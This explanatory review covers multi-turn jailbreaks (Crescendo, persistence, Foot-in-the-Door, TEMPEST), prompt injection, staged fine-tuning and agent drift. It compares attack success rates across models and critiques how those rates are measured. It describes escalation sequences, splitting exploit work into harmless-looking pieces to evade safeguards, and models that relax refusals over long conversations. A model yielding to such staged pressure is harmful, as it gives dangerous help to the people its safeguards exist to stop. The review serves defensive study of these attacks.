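# Why AI safety behaviors withstand sudden attacks but weaken under gradual pressure

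## What are sudden and gradual attacks on a model's safety behavior?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models. Before release, they train the models further to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A model's safety behavior is how it learned in that training to respond to harmful requests, mainly by refusing but also by warning the user or redirecting the conversation.

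A sudden attack tries to get a harmful answer from a model with a single message. A gradual attack is a conversation that starts with harmless questions and moves in small steps towards the same answer. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how models often refuse a harmful request, then comply once the same goal is spread over several turns. Researchers report that safety behavior weakens in a similar way when someone retrains a model in stages, and when an AI system runs for a long time.

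### How a chat model comes to refuse

After its first training on text, a model continues whatever text it is given, harmful or not. Developers usually teach it to refuse in two steps, a sequence that *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes as one standard line of safety training. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example requests with good replies and train the model to produce similar replies. Fine-tuning is any further training of an already trained model on new examples, and it changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The second step is preference training, which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better one marked. For safety, the prompt is a harmful request, the better reply is safe, and the worse reply complies.

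In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use these pairs to train a second language model, the reward model, to score replies. If people preferred reply *y* to reply *y′* for a prompt *x*, the reward model should learn to score *y* higher, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. The chat model then writes replies, and training shifts it towards those that score well. Direct preference optimization leaves out the reward model and trains the chat model to raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. Some developers also have an AI model make the comparisons using a list of written principles, as Anthropic, the company behind Claude, did in its Constitutional AI method.

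*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes the usual setup for this training, in which the model writes one reply to a conversation from a dataset and the reward model scores only that reply. This kind of training is known to favor the immediate turn over the conversation as a whole. Even when the conversation is long, its earlier replies come from the dataset, so the model gets little practice at dealing with the consequences of its own earlier replies.

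Li and colleagues prove that a low training loss puts no useful limit on how often a model's safety behavior fails over a whole conversation, unless one assumes something about which conversations the training examples cover. Two models can have identical losses even if one replies unsafely at every turn and the other never does.

Models are commonly trained one reply at a time, but the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes newer methods that optimize whole conversations. It is hard to tell from outside how far the leading developers have moved in that direction. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a model released that September, describes this stage of training in a few lines.

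### What a model reads at each turn

Context is all the text a model reads before its next reply. A chat model carries nothing else over from one turn to the next. Anthropic's interface for developers is stateless, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, so the developer's program resends the full history with every new message, although a trial feature can store the history for a short time instead. Each reply becomes part of the input for the following turn, as Anthropic's *Context windows* describes, and the company's current models can take in up to a million tokens, or word fragments. The model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation, so only the text changes, and the model writes a good part of that text itself.

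A model that refuses a direct request may begin to comply when the user works up to it gradually. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) includes an example. The paper studies a small model from Meta, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a copy that other researchers had hardened against attacks. Both refuse when a user asks outright how to make a certain improvised weapon. In the example conversation, the user first asks what the Finns used for defense in the Winter War of 1939–40, then about homemade defenses, and then about one particular weapon. In the fourth message, the user asks how the Finns made it, and the model begins to explain.

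That fourth message is not objectionable by itself, because "them" refers to nothing without the earlier conversation. The harmful meaning comes from the context, most of which is the model's own account of the history.

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced this method as Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It is a form of escalation, an attack that starts with harmless requests and moves towards a harmful one over several turns. In persistence, by contrast, a user repeats or rewords the same harmful request after a refusal. Both are multi-turn attacks in the broad sense that the user sends several messages to get one harmful answer. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) use a narrower definition that distinguishes organizing harmful intent across turns from simply asking again. They found 45 distinct attack methods in the literature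 up to August 2026.

### The same contrast in training and in agents

Conversation is one of three settings in which sudden and gradual pressure can be compared.

| Setting | Sudden pressure | Gradual pressure | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | One message meant to obtain the harmful answer at once | A conversation in which each message goes a little further | The context; the weights stay fixed |
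| Fine-tuning | One training run on harmful examples | A series of small runs, each with a slight effect | The weights |
| Agents | One injected instruction | Long operation over many steps, with or without an attacker | The context; the weights stay fixed |

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety behavior as well as instill it. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can train it further, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. A developer who screens the training data might well notice one large batch of harmful examples, but may miss small batches that each change the model slightly.

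An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action with a tool, such as running code or opening a web page, and reads the result before acting again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models used as chatbots. The sudden attack on an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file for the agent to read. Given ten attempts, attackers succeed about half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2026).

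An agent can come under gradual pressure without an attacker. A model's accuracy and recall decline as its context grows, and Anthropic recommends that long-running agents use a function that replaces earlier parts of the context with a summary. A rule that the user stated at the start may then appear only in the summary, or not at all. Drift is the general term for a change in behavior that builds up over many steps, with or without an attacker.

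All three settings involve many small steps that are each acceptable alone but add up to something that would be unacceptable if someone proposed it all at once. A per-step check, which examines each message, action or training example by itself, is therefore weak in all three.

An attack in conversation affects only that conversation, while a change to the weights affects everyone who later uses the retrained model. An explanation of one kind of attack may therefore not apply to the other. If an attack in conversation succeeds because the model gives too much weight to recent text, that doesn't explain why a series of small training runs would remove refusals. A developer can check a suspicious conversation by giving it to a fresh copy of the same model, but checking a fine-tuned model requires a saved copy of the original for comparison.

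### What an attack success rate measures

Most of the evidence on chat attacks is reported as an attack success rate, nominally the share of attacks that obtained the harmful answer according to a judge, which is usually another language model. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, researchers normally count goals, such as one particular forbidden request, and record a goal as reached if any of several tries succeeded. The rate depends heavily on the judge and the number of tries.

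Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack's measured success can depend heavily on how the replies are judged. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests each. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model scored whether the answer was specific and convincing. Replies from one of the models explain much of the difference, because in 31 of 50 cases it had merely translated the request back into English.

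Errors in a judge can also create differences between models where none exist. Suppose an attack truly succeeds with probability α. A judge that recognizes real successes at rate TPR and wrongly passes failures at rate FPR will report, on average,

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both actually fail half the time, and a judge that is right in 80% of cases on each. The judge underestimates one system's failure rate at 46% and overestimates the other's at 60%, because it errs in different directions on the two. This matters for gradual attacks because a long conversation about history or fiction produces replies quite unlike the reply to a blunt request, and a judge may well make different mistakes on them.

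If each independent try at an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues put the same 50 undisguised requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model. According to their language-model judge, none succeeded on a single try, but half succeeded at least once in 100 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons that don't account for the number of tries. One compared a method given 392 tries per goal with a rival given one, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%.

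Multi-turn attacks allow more tries than single-prompt attacks. A ten-turn conversation gives the judge up to ten replies to assess, and attackers often backtrack as well, withdrawing a refused message and trying another. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran 20 automated attacks per goal and allowed each one up to ten turns and ten backtracks. They also found that their AI judge's verdicts did not always match their own definition of success, and they manually carried out the five attacks that they went on to study.

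### Three claims that need different evidence

People who call gradual attacks the greater danger may mean that such attacks succeed more often, that they succeed *because* they are gradual, or that they are harder to detect. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the other two.

A fair comparison of how often gradual and sudden attacks succeed would use the same goals, model, judge and number of tries for both. Published figures seldom meet that standard. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that 54.2% of their automated Crescendo attacks succeeded on the hardened model, against an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks, but the lower figure comes from another team's experiments with different attacks. Developers' own tests do not settle the question either. For single prompts, Anthropic reports the share of harmless replies (94.67% for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt,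 the standing instructions that a product adds), while for conversations it reports the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. These measures are too different to compare directly. Anthropic's reviewers saw the model sometimes relax a limit it had already set, and the company lists maintaining a safety judgment through a long conversation as an area for improvement.

Even if a fair comparison found that gradual attacks succeed more often, gradualness might not be the cause. Gradual conversations also tend to be longer and contain more requests, and Li and colleagues note in *SoK* that existing studies rarely separate the effect of staging from that of added length. Repetition alone could produce a large gap. If a model has a steady 2% chance of failing at each turn, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing at least once in 20 turns. To show that the build-up itself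 causes the extra successes, an experiment has to hold the number of messages and the amount of text fixed and vary only the order or content of the steps. Persistence is a natural comparison because it involves repetition without build-up. The equivalent test in fine-tuning is to compare using the same examples in one run with spreading them over many.

Detecting attacks is the job of the monitor, the safeguard that watches a deployed system. Its task is harder than that of a judge, which is given the attacker's goal and scores the result against it. The monitor has to infer the goal from its input, which may be one message, one whole conversation or several linked conversations. Russinovich and colleagues argue that filters can learn to block a known single-message attack because its text is recognizably malicious, while the messages in a Crescendo conversation look innocent. This is plausible,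 but the argument is based on how the text looks. Testing it means running a monitor on both kinds of attack and on ordinary conversations, such as students asking about the Winter War, then comparing the share of each kind of attack caught at the same rate of false alarms.

An attack can also go unnoticed and still fail. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, and the firm spent about 74 hours trying to make the model produce working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In ten sessions, the testers instead split the task into pieces that were each defensive or educational, which Anthropic's policy allows. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit, and in the other four, a second, less capable model had to supply the critical steps.

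## How much more often do attacks succeed when spread over many turns?

Multi-turn attacks succeed more often than single-turn attacks on most of the models tested in 2025 and 2026, but the gap varies widely. In one test of 15 commercial models, the multi-turn success rate was 55 percentage points higher than the single-turn rate on one model and 35 points lower on another. The gap also depends on which single-turn attacks are used for comparison, because a well-disguised request succeeds far more often than a blunt one.

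Early evidence came from MHJ, a collection that a team led by Nathaniel Li published in 2024. It contains 537 attacks that people carried out in conversations of two to 34 turns. According to *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025), these attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on a standard set of harmful requests, while automated single-turn attacks had success rates in the single digits. Because the multi-turn attacks were also carried out by people rather than programs, the extra turns may account for only part of the difference. When *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replayed the conversations to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, 40.2% or 70.1% still succeeded on the first try, depending on which of two models acted as judge.

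### Fifteen commercial models

The broadest recent comparison comes from Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt each message to the model's previous reply. Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table shows the eight models with the largest changes, along with Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-turn rate.

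| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
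| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

Which model has the biggest gap depends on how the gap is measured. GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold and Gemini 3 Pro's fourfold, but Gemini's rise was more than twice as large in percentage points. Neither measure is ideal for models that start at such different levels, since a rate of 34% cannot rise ninefold. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, avoid that problem. The odds of a successful attack rose about 12-fold on both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and about 15-fold on Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. By this measure, spreading attacks over many turns affected GPT-5.4, which had a strong single-turn record, about as much as the other two models, which had much weaker ones.

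Amazon's Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-turn ones. Extra turns should never make an attack less likely to succeed, because the attacker can always open with the best single-turn prompt. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of tests contained different attacks. Conley and Chang tested the same models both ways but did not match the attacks' goals. For example, their single-turn prompts worked best for hate speech, profanity and specialized advice, whereas the multi-turn categories included murder, bomb threats and the extraction of a model's hidden instructions. The same mismatch could have widened or narrowed the gaps on the other models.

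The roughly 466 multi-turn attacks on each model also came from only about 97 conversations, but Conley and Chang calculate their margins of error as if every attack were an independent trial. For GPT-5.4, this gives a margin of about 4 percentage points either way. If attacks within one conversation tended to succeed or fail together, the margin could be nearly 9 points. The large gaps in the table would remain with the wider margin, but the more resistant models would be too close to rank. For instance, the five Claude models had multi-turn rates between 11.16% and 16.20%.

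Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would normally add, so the rates do not describe what users of those products would encounter. They took the success and failure labels from Cisco's existing data and did not recheck them. Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. In its blog post about the study, it argues that security has to come from outside the model and mentions the product it sells for that purpose. Cisco also reports in the post that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones in its earlier study of eight models with public weights, and that the multi-turn rate reached 92.78% on Mistral Large-2.

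Gradual escalation was the least successful of the five multi-turn strategies in the closed-model study. Averaged over all 15 models, it worked 20.04% of the time, compared with 29.89% for role-play, in which the attacker assigns the model a character. The other three strategies were rephrasing a refused request, misleading the model with ambiguity, and splitting a task into pieces and reassembling the answers. Cisco's headline figures therefore measure the success of multi-turn attacks in general, only some of which escalate gradually.

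### How the single-turn comparison changes the gap

Promptfoo, a company that makes software for attacking models, also tested GPT-5.2. Its *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025) reports attack success rates of 4.3% for plain harmful requests, 61.0% for single messages that disguise the request, and 78.5% for multi-turn techniques. The first figure is close to the 4.74% that Conley and Chang measured for their single-turn prompts. The multi-turn rate was 18 times the rate for plain requests but only 1.3 times the rate for disguised ones. Promptfoo ran the test within hours of the model's release, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Single-turn defenses also fail against attackers who search long enough for a prompt that works.

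Keeping the final message the same makes the comparison fairer. In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) used GPT-5 to help write 1,500 five-message conversations that began with innocent questions about a topic and ended with a harmful request. They sent each final message to seven models twice, once at the end of the full conversation and once alone. A language model judged the answers, and in a validation test it agreed with human judges 98% of the time.

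For the 1,000 conversations about illegal activities, the earlier messages made a large difference to some models:

| Model | Final message alone | With the earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% |

The other 500 conversations asked for offensive content, and including the conversation history sometimes made these attacks less successful. It lowered the success rate from 78.8% to 68.2% on GPT-5 Mini and from 73.8% to 66.0% on GPT-4o. The final message alone was already a strong attack on these models because it included an excuse for asking, and the earlier messages may have given the models more reason to refuse. In preliminary tests, Kumarappan and Mujoo noticed that more frequent mentions of the sensitive topic led to more refusals.

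This design is cleaner than Cisco's, but it covers very few kinds of attack. All the conversations about illegal activities follow one script, which does not adapt when the model refuses, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's near-perfect record covers only two scripts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model in the same family, did far worse against the attacks that Song and colleagues assembled, with about 68% to 70% succeeding on the first try.

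Song and colleagues also compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same harmful goals. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single-turn attacks worked least well, six-turn attacks raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points. These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of extra turns, because Song and colleagues repeatedly generated multi-turn attacks, tried them on several models and kept those that succeeded. The single-turn attacks came from a different program and did not go through the same selection.

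### Fifty replies to a user who keeps asking

Most of these conversations last only a few turns. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed conversations for 51 replies to see what happens when a user persists with the same harmful goal. They tested three models with public weights, one each from OpenAI, Meta and Google, on two requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building a weapon. A second copy of the tested model played the user and was instructed to keep pursuing the original request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled every reply as safe or unsafe.

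Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the 51st it was 15% to 44%. Salmani and Lewis count messages from both sides, so they call these replies depth 11 and depth 101. For shorter conversations, they had both sides write two alternatives at every step and judged every reply in the resulting tree. The tree doubles in size with each message, so for longer conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths for each model and request.

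Salmani and Lewis measured the share of safe replies at each point in the conversation and let the conversation continue after a failure, so the decline in these percentages means that the replies themselves became less safe. An attack success rate, by contrast, can rise just because a longer conversation contains more replies.

Part of the decline may still come from models that give in once and then keep giving unsafe replies. On the weapons request, the share of safe replies from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 100% at the first reply to 55% at the sixth. This would happen if roughly 11% of the conversations that were still safe turned unsafe at each reply and none ever recovered. At that rate, fewer than 1% would remain safe by the 51st reply, but 38% were safe. Either the model often returned to refusing, or some conversations were much more resistant than others. In both cases, the decline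 is steepest early on.

The model's replies continued to get worse even though the simulated user's messages did not become more openly harmful. Llama Guard classified a growing share of those messages as safe, about half or more for much of the conversation after the first 30 or 40 messages. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions, which remain in the context, influence later replies. They do not claim this is the cause, because a message can look harmless on its own and still refer back to the harmful request. Length, repetition and the model's own earlier replies also increased together in these conversations.

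The study shows that safety behavior can erode substantially under persistence alone, without disguise or planned escalation, in three models from three developers. It used only two requests and one automated judge, so it does not show how often this happens across the range of harmful requests. The largest of the three models also has only 26 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems.

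### Models that move in opposite directions

Some models become safer as an attack continues. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) tested this with 466 questions that patients might ask a medical chatbot, such as whether bleach is safe for cleaning a wound. Another model then wrote three follow-up messages to push for a harmful answer, choosing its tactics freely after reading each reply. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or more counted as unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe answers at each turn.

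| Turn | GPT-4.1-mini, attacked by GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacked by GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacked by a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.8% | 31.8% | 32.8% |
| 2 | 77.7% | 28.3% | 49.4% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 10.5% | 27.7% (unreliable) |
| 4 | 78.8% | 4.1% | 33.7% (unreliable) |

GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially gave unsafe answers at statistically indistinguishable rates. After three messages from the same attacker, GPT-4.1-mini gave them 19 times as often as Claude. A single-turn test would not have shown this difference. Claude explicitly described the user's messages as manipulation in 0.9% of first replies and 38.8% of fourth replies, so the longer conversation seems to have given it more evidence of bad intent.

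The attacker in that comparison, GPT-4o-mini, was fairly weak, however. About half of its first follow-ups just restated the request generically, which was enough to break down GPT-4.1-mini's safety behavior but not Claude's. Sheoran and Hao also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attack another copy of itself, and it appealed more often to medical authority and academic purpose. The share of unsafe answers at turn 2 was then 49.4%, compared with 28.3% when GPT-4o-mini was the attacker.

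The results after turn 2 in that run are unclear because the attacking copy of Claude often refused to write an attack. It refused in 7.9% of conversations at turn 2, 32.2% at turn 3 and 53.9% at turn 4. The testing program did not detect these refusals and passed them to the defending copy as if a user had written them. A refusal is easy to answer safely, and the judge scored these answers like any others, which makes the defender look safer than it was. If all of these answers at turn 4 were safe, the unsafe rate in the remaining conversations would have been about 73%, more than double the 33.7% in the table.

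GPT-4o-mini never refused to attack, so these refusals do not affect the contrast between the two models under that attacker. Claude's fall to 4.1% is therefore a real result against GPT-4o-mini, but it is not a reason to expect the same against a better attacker. The attacker's strength also mattered for GPT-4.1-mini, whose unsafe rate at turn 4 was 58.6% when the follow-up messages were written in advance, about 20 points lower than under the live attack.

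The threshold for an unsafe answer was also fairly low. Nearly 70% of GPT-4.1-mini's first answers to questions that invited a diagnosis counted as unsafe, before any attack had begun. Full violations (a score of 5) were much rarer, rising from 13 of the 466 conversations at turn 1 to 38 at turn 4. That proportional increase was slightly larger than for unsafe answers as a whole, but the model fully gave in to about 8% of the attacks, not 79%.

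### The effect of reasoning before answering

xAI offers Grok 4.1 Fast with and without the ability to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and Conley and Chang tested both versions in the same way. Reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%, but that of single-turn attacks only from 34.15% to 23.98%. This reduced the odds of success about tenfold for multi-turn attacks and less than twofold for single-turn attacks. Reasoning may help a model detect where a conversation is heading, but this interpretation is tentative because the attack sets differed.

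Young found a reduction of similar size in two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He used TEMPEST, an automated attack that Andy Zhou and Ron Arel introduced earlier in 2025. TEMPEST runs up to six conversations at once, each up to five turns long, and drops those that are going badly. It switches between seven tactics according to how the model resists. Young tested it on ten models with 100 harmful requests each. It succeeded on 97% of requests with Kimi K2 and 42% with Kimi K2 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering.

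Young treats this as a controlled test of reasoning because the two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but Moonshot AI released them as separate models, so their training may also differ. Grok's setting is the better test in this respect, because Conley and Chang describe it as a single switch on the same model. The two results also concern somewhat different attacks. Successful attacks on Kimi K2 without reasoning took an average of 1.6 turns, so many of them needed only one message. At least part of the benefit of reasoning for Kimi was therefore better resistance to sudden attacks.

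In Young's tests, TEMPEST, a framework for multi-turn attacks, succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests with six of the ten models, usually in few turns. Mistral Large 3 complied with the first message for all 100 requests, so in practice the attack on it was single-turn. Young did not run a separate single-turn test and instead compared his results with published figures for other models.

On the more resistant models, TEMPEST made many more attempts. GPT-OSS-20B answered an average of about 80 messages per request, spread over parallel conversations, and the attack succeeded on 78% of requests. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the average was 28 messages. DeepSeek V3.1 both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked for all ten models, which Young lists as a limitation. A second judge agreed with DeepSeek in 78.8% of 500 sampled conversations, and where they disagreed, DeepSeek was more often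 the one that rated the reply harmful.

Reasoning does not help against every attack. Young's review of earlier research describes an attack that takes over a model's visible reasoning and cuts refusals from 98% to below 2%. It also describes a study in which reasoning models became safer with their reasoning turned off. He suggests that reasoning protects against general attacks but gives attackers another target for attacks designed to exploit it. Even in the two favorable cases, more than 40% of multi-turn attacks succeeded.

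### What developers report about newer models

The models in these studies are mostly one or more generations old, and developers' own tests suggest that newer ones resist longer attacks better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a multi-turn test in which automated attackers adapt their approach to the model's answers. OpenAI reports results by the number of attempts the attacker gets, and the model passes at *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better on this test than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of Astra's training, and they differed considerably from the ones it trained on, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognize particular attacks.

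OpenAI's single-turn test uses a different measure, the share of a fixed set of adversarial prompts that the model refuses, so the two results do not show whether the gap between sudden and gradual attacks has narrowed. In a separate account of its cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests overall in a set of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the system card tests on the model without the classifiers and other safeguards it is deployed with.

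Anthropic's results show that resistance to single-turn attacks and resistance to multi-turn attacks can change separately from one model to the next. Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both settings.

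Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as Sonnet 4.6 but tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation. Claude Opus 5, released the following month, behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests. When users asked how to make a dangerous activity less harmful, its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic considers desirable.

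## Is it the gradual build-up that works, or just more attempts and more text?

Multi-turn attacks differ from single-turn attacks in several ways, any of which could explain why they often succeed more. They allow more tries, and they give the model more text to read, which might weaken safety behavior whatever the text contains. Their messages also usually start out harmless and become harmful. The conversation may also set up a framing, such as a professional role or a story, that the attacker could have put in a single message.

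Many published comparisons don't separate these explanations. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time over five turns, compared with 35% in one turn. It attributes the difference to the attacker steering the conversation gradually and learning from each reply. However, five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Tries at the same request are not fully independent, so repetition alone would probably succeed less often than that, but the two figures are not evidence that the build-up helped.

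Song and colleagues found that the gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks widened as the number of turns grew, but this result has a different weakness. They grouped the attacks by how many turns each had needed to succeed, so the six-turn group may contain the goals that resist shorter attacks. If so, the gap would widen even if the extra turns did not help achieve an ordinary goal.

A fairer design gives both kinds of attack about the same number of tries. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) allows each multi-turn attack one conversation of up to five turns, and a single-turn method called PAIR up to five queries. PAIR's attacking model uses each reply to improve its next prompt, but the target model never sees the earlier attempts. If the multi-turn attacks still succeed more often, the number of tries doesn't explain it.

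### Repeating the request

In their survey *SoK*, Li and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests using a direct request, persistence, and escalation. Persistence and escalation were each allowed up to ten turns. For persistence, an attacking model slightly reworded the request after each refusal. For escalation, they used a published attack called Foot-in-the-Door. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if any reply scored at least 4.

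| Model | Direct request | Persistence | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence raised the success rate by only two to six percentage points. With an independent 12% chance of success on each of ten tries, about 72% of the attacks on GPT-4o would have succeeded, but only 18% did. A model that refuses a request once will usually refuse a lightly reworded version too, so extra tries of this kind add little.

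Persistence was far more effective in Salmani and Lewis's experiment, where the simulated user had more freedom to change approach while pursuing the same goal. Their classifier also counted any unsafe reply, whereas Li and colleagues counted only replies with a high harmfulness score. The result in the table therefore applies to near-identical repetition, not to every user who keeps pushing.

Li and colleagues describe the persistence and escalation conversations as comparable in length, but this applies more to the number of turns than to the amount of text. Refusals tend to be short and helpful answers long, so the escalating conversations probably contained much more text. Persistence also fills the context with refusals, which may make the next refusal more likely. The experiment is good evidence against repetition as the explanation, but weaker evidence against the amount of text.

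### The order of the steps

A second experiment in *SoK* comes closer to isolating the effect of question order. Before each of 50 harmful requests, Li and colleagues asked the model a series of preparatory questions from a dataset of questions graded by how malicious they are. The questions either became more malicious, stayed at a low level of malice, or covered the range of levels in shuffled order. All three conditions had the same number of turns.

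| Model | Rising | Low throughout | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li and colleagues write that the rising order was strongest on all seven models, but it only tied for first on three of them. On both Vicuna models, low-level questions without any escalation worked just as well, and on Mistral the shuffled order did. Each request accounts for two percentage points, so several of the other differences amount to a handful of requests. The rising order had a large advantage over both alternatives only on Llama-3, where it succeeded on 41 of 50 requests, compared with 23 and 24.

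The Vicuna results suggest that the order of questions can matter even if escalation isn't necessary. Mild questions alone produced near-total success, while putting harsher questions early cut the success rate to about a quarter. This may be because a harsh early question triggers a refusal, which then stays in the context. If so, gradual escalation helps by avoiding an early refusal, and a conversation that stays mild until the last message also avoids one.

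Evenly spaced steps are not always best either. Li and colleagues also tested seven ways of dividing the same total increase in malice into four steps. Even steps had the highest average success rate at the end, 90%, while the other schedules averaged 71% to 85%. But on Llama-3, even steps reached 68%, while a schedule that paused early and finished with a larger jump reached 96%. That schedule reached only 28% on Qwen2, where even steps succeeded every time.

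These differences are too noisy to support fine distinctions between schedules. All seven schedules began with a step of the same size, so their success rates after that step should have been similar, but on Mistral they ranged from 38% to 80%. The choice of questions, or chance, evidently made a large difference. The round-by-round results show more clearly how much build-up the attacks needed on each model. After one step, at least 98% of attacks had succeeded on Vicuna-7B, while almost none had on Llama-3, where most needed three steps.

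### Equal budgets and stricter judges

Attacks also differ in how much searching they do and who judges whether they worked. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks on four models under common conditions, using 159 harmful requests. They first gave each attack the settings from its original paper, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Finally, they counted an attack as successful only if three different AI judges agreed. The table shows the effect of these controls on GPT-4o.

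| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

Several attacks depended heavily on the larger budget. Across the four models, the smaller budget cut ActorBreaker's success rate by 20 to 36 percentage points and X-Teaming's by 16 to 31. Both are designed to abandon an unpromising conversation and start another, so part of their reported success came from trying many conversations. Crescendo's rate barely changed, ranging from a gain of 5.0 points to a loss of 3.2. It also tries again after refusals, but most of its successes came within ten exchanges.

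The controls can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On GPT-5, Chain of Attack originally succeeded 81.1% of the time and Crescendo 24.1%. With the small budget and three judges, the rates were 11.3% and 18.3%. Published figures for the same attack can also differ widely. Zhang and colleagues measured a 92.5% success rate for Chain of Attack on GPT-4o with the original settings, while another 2026 comparison reports 17.5%.

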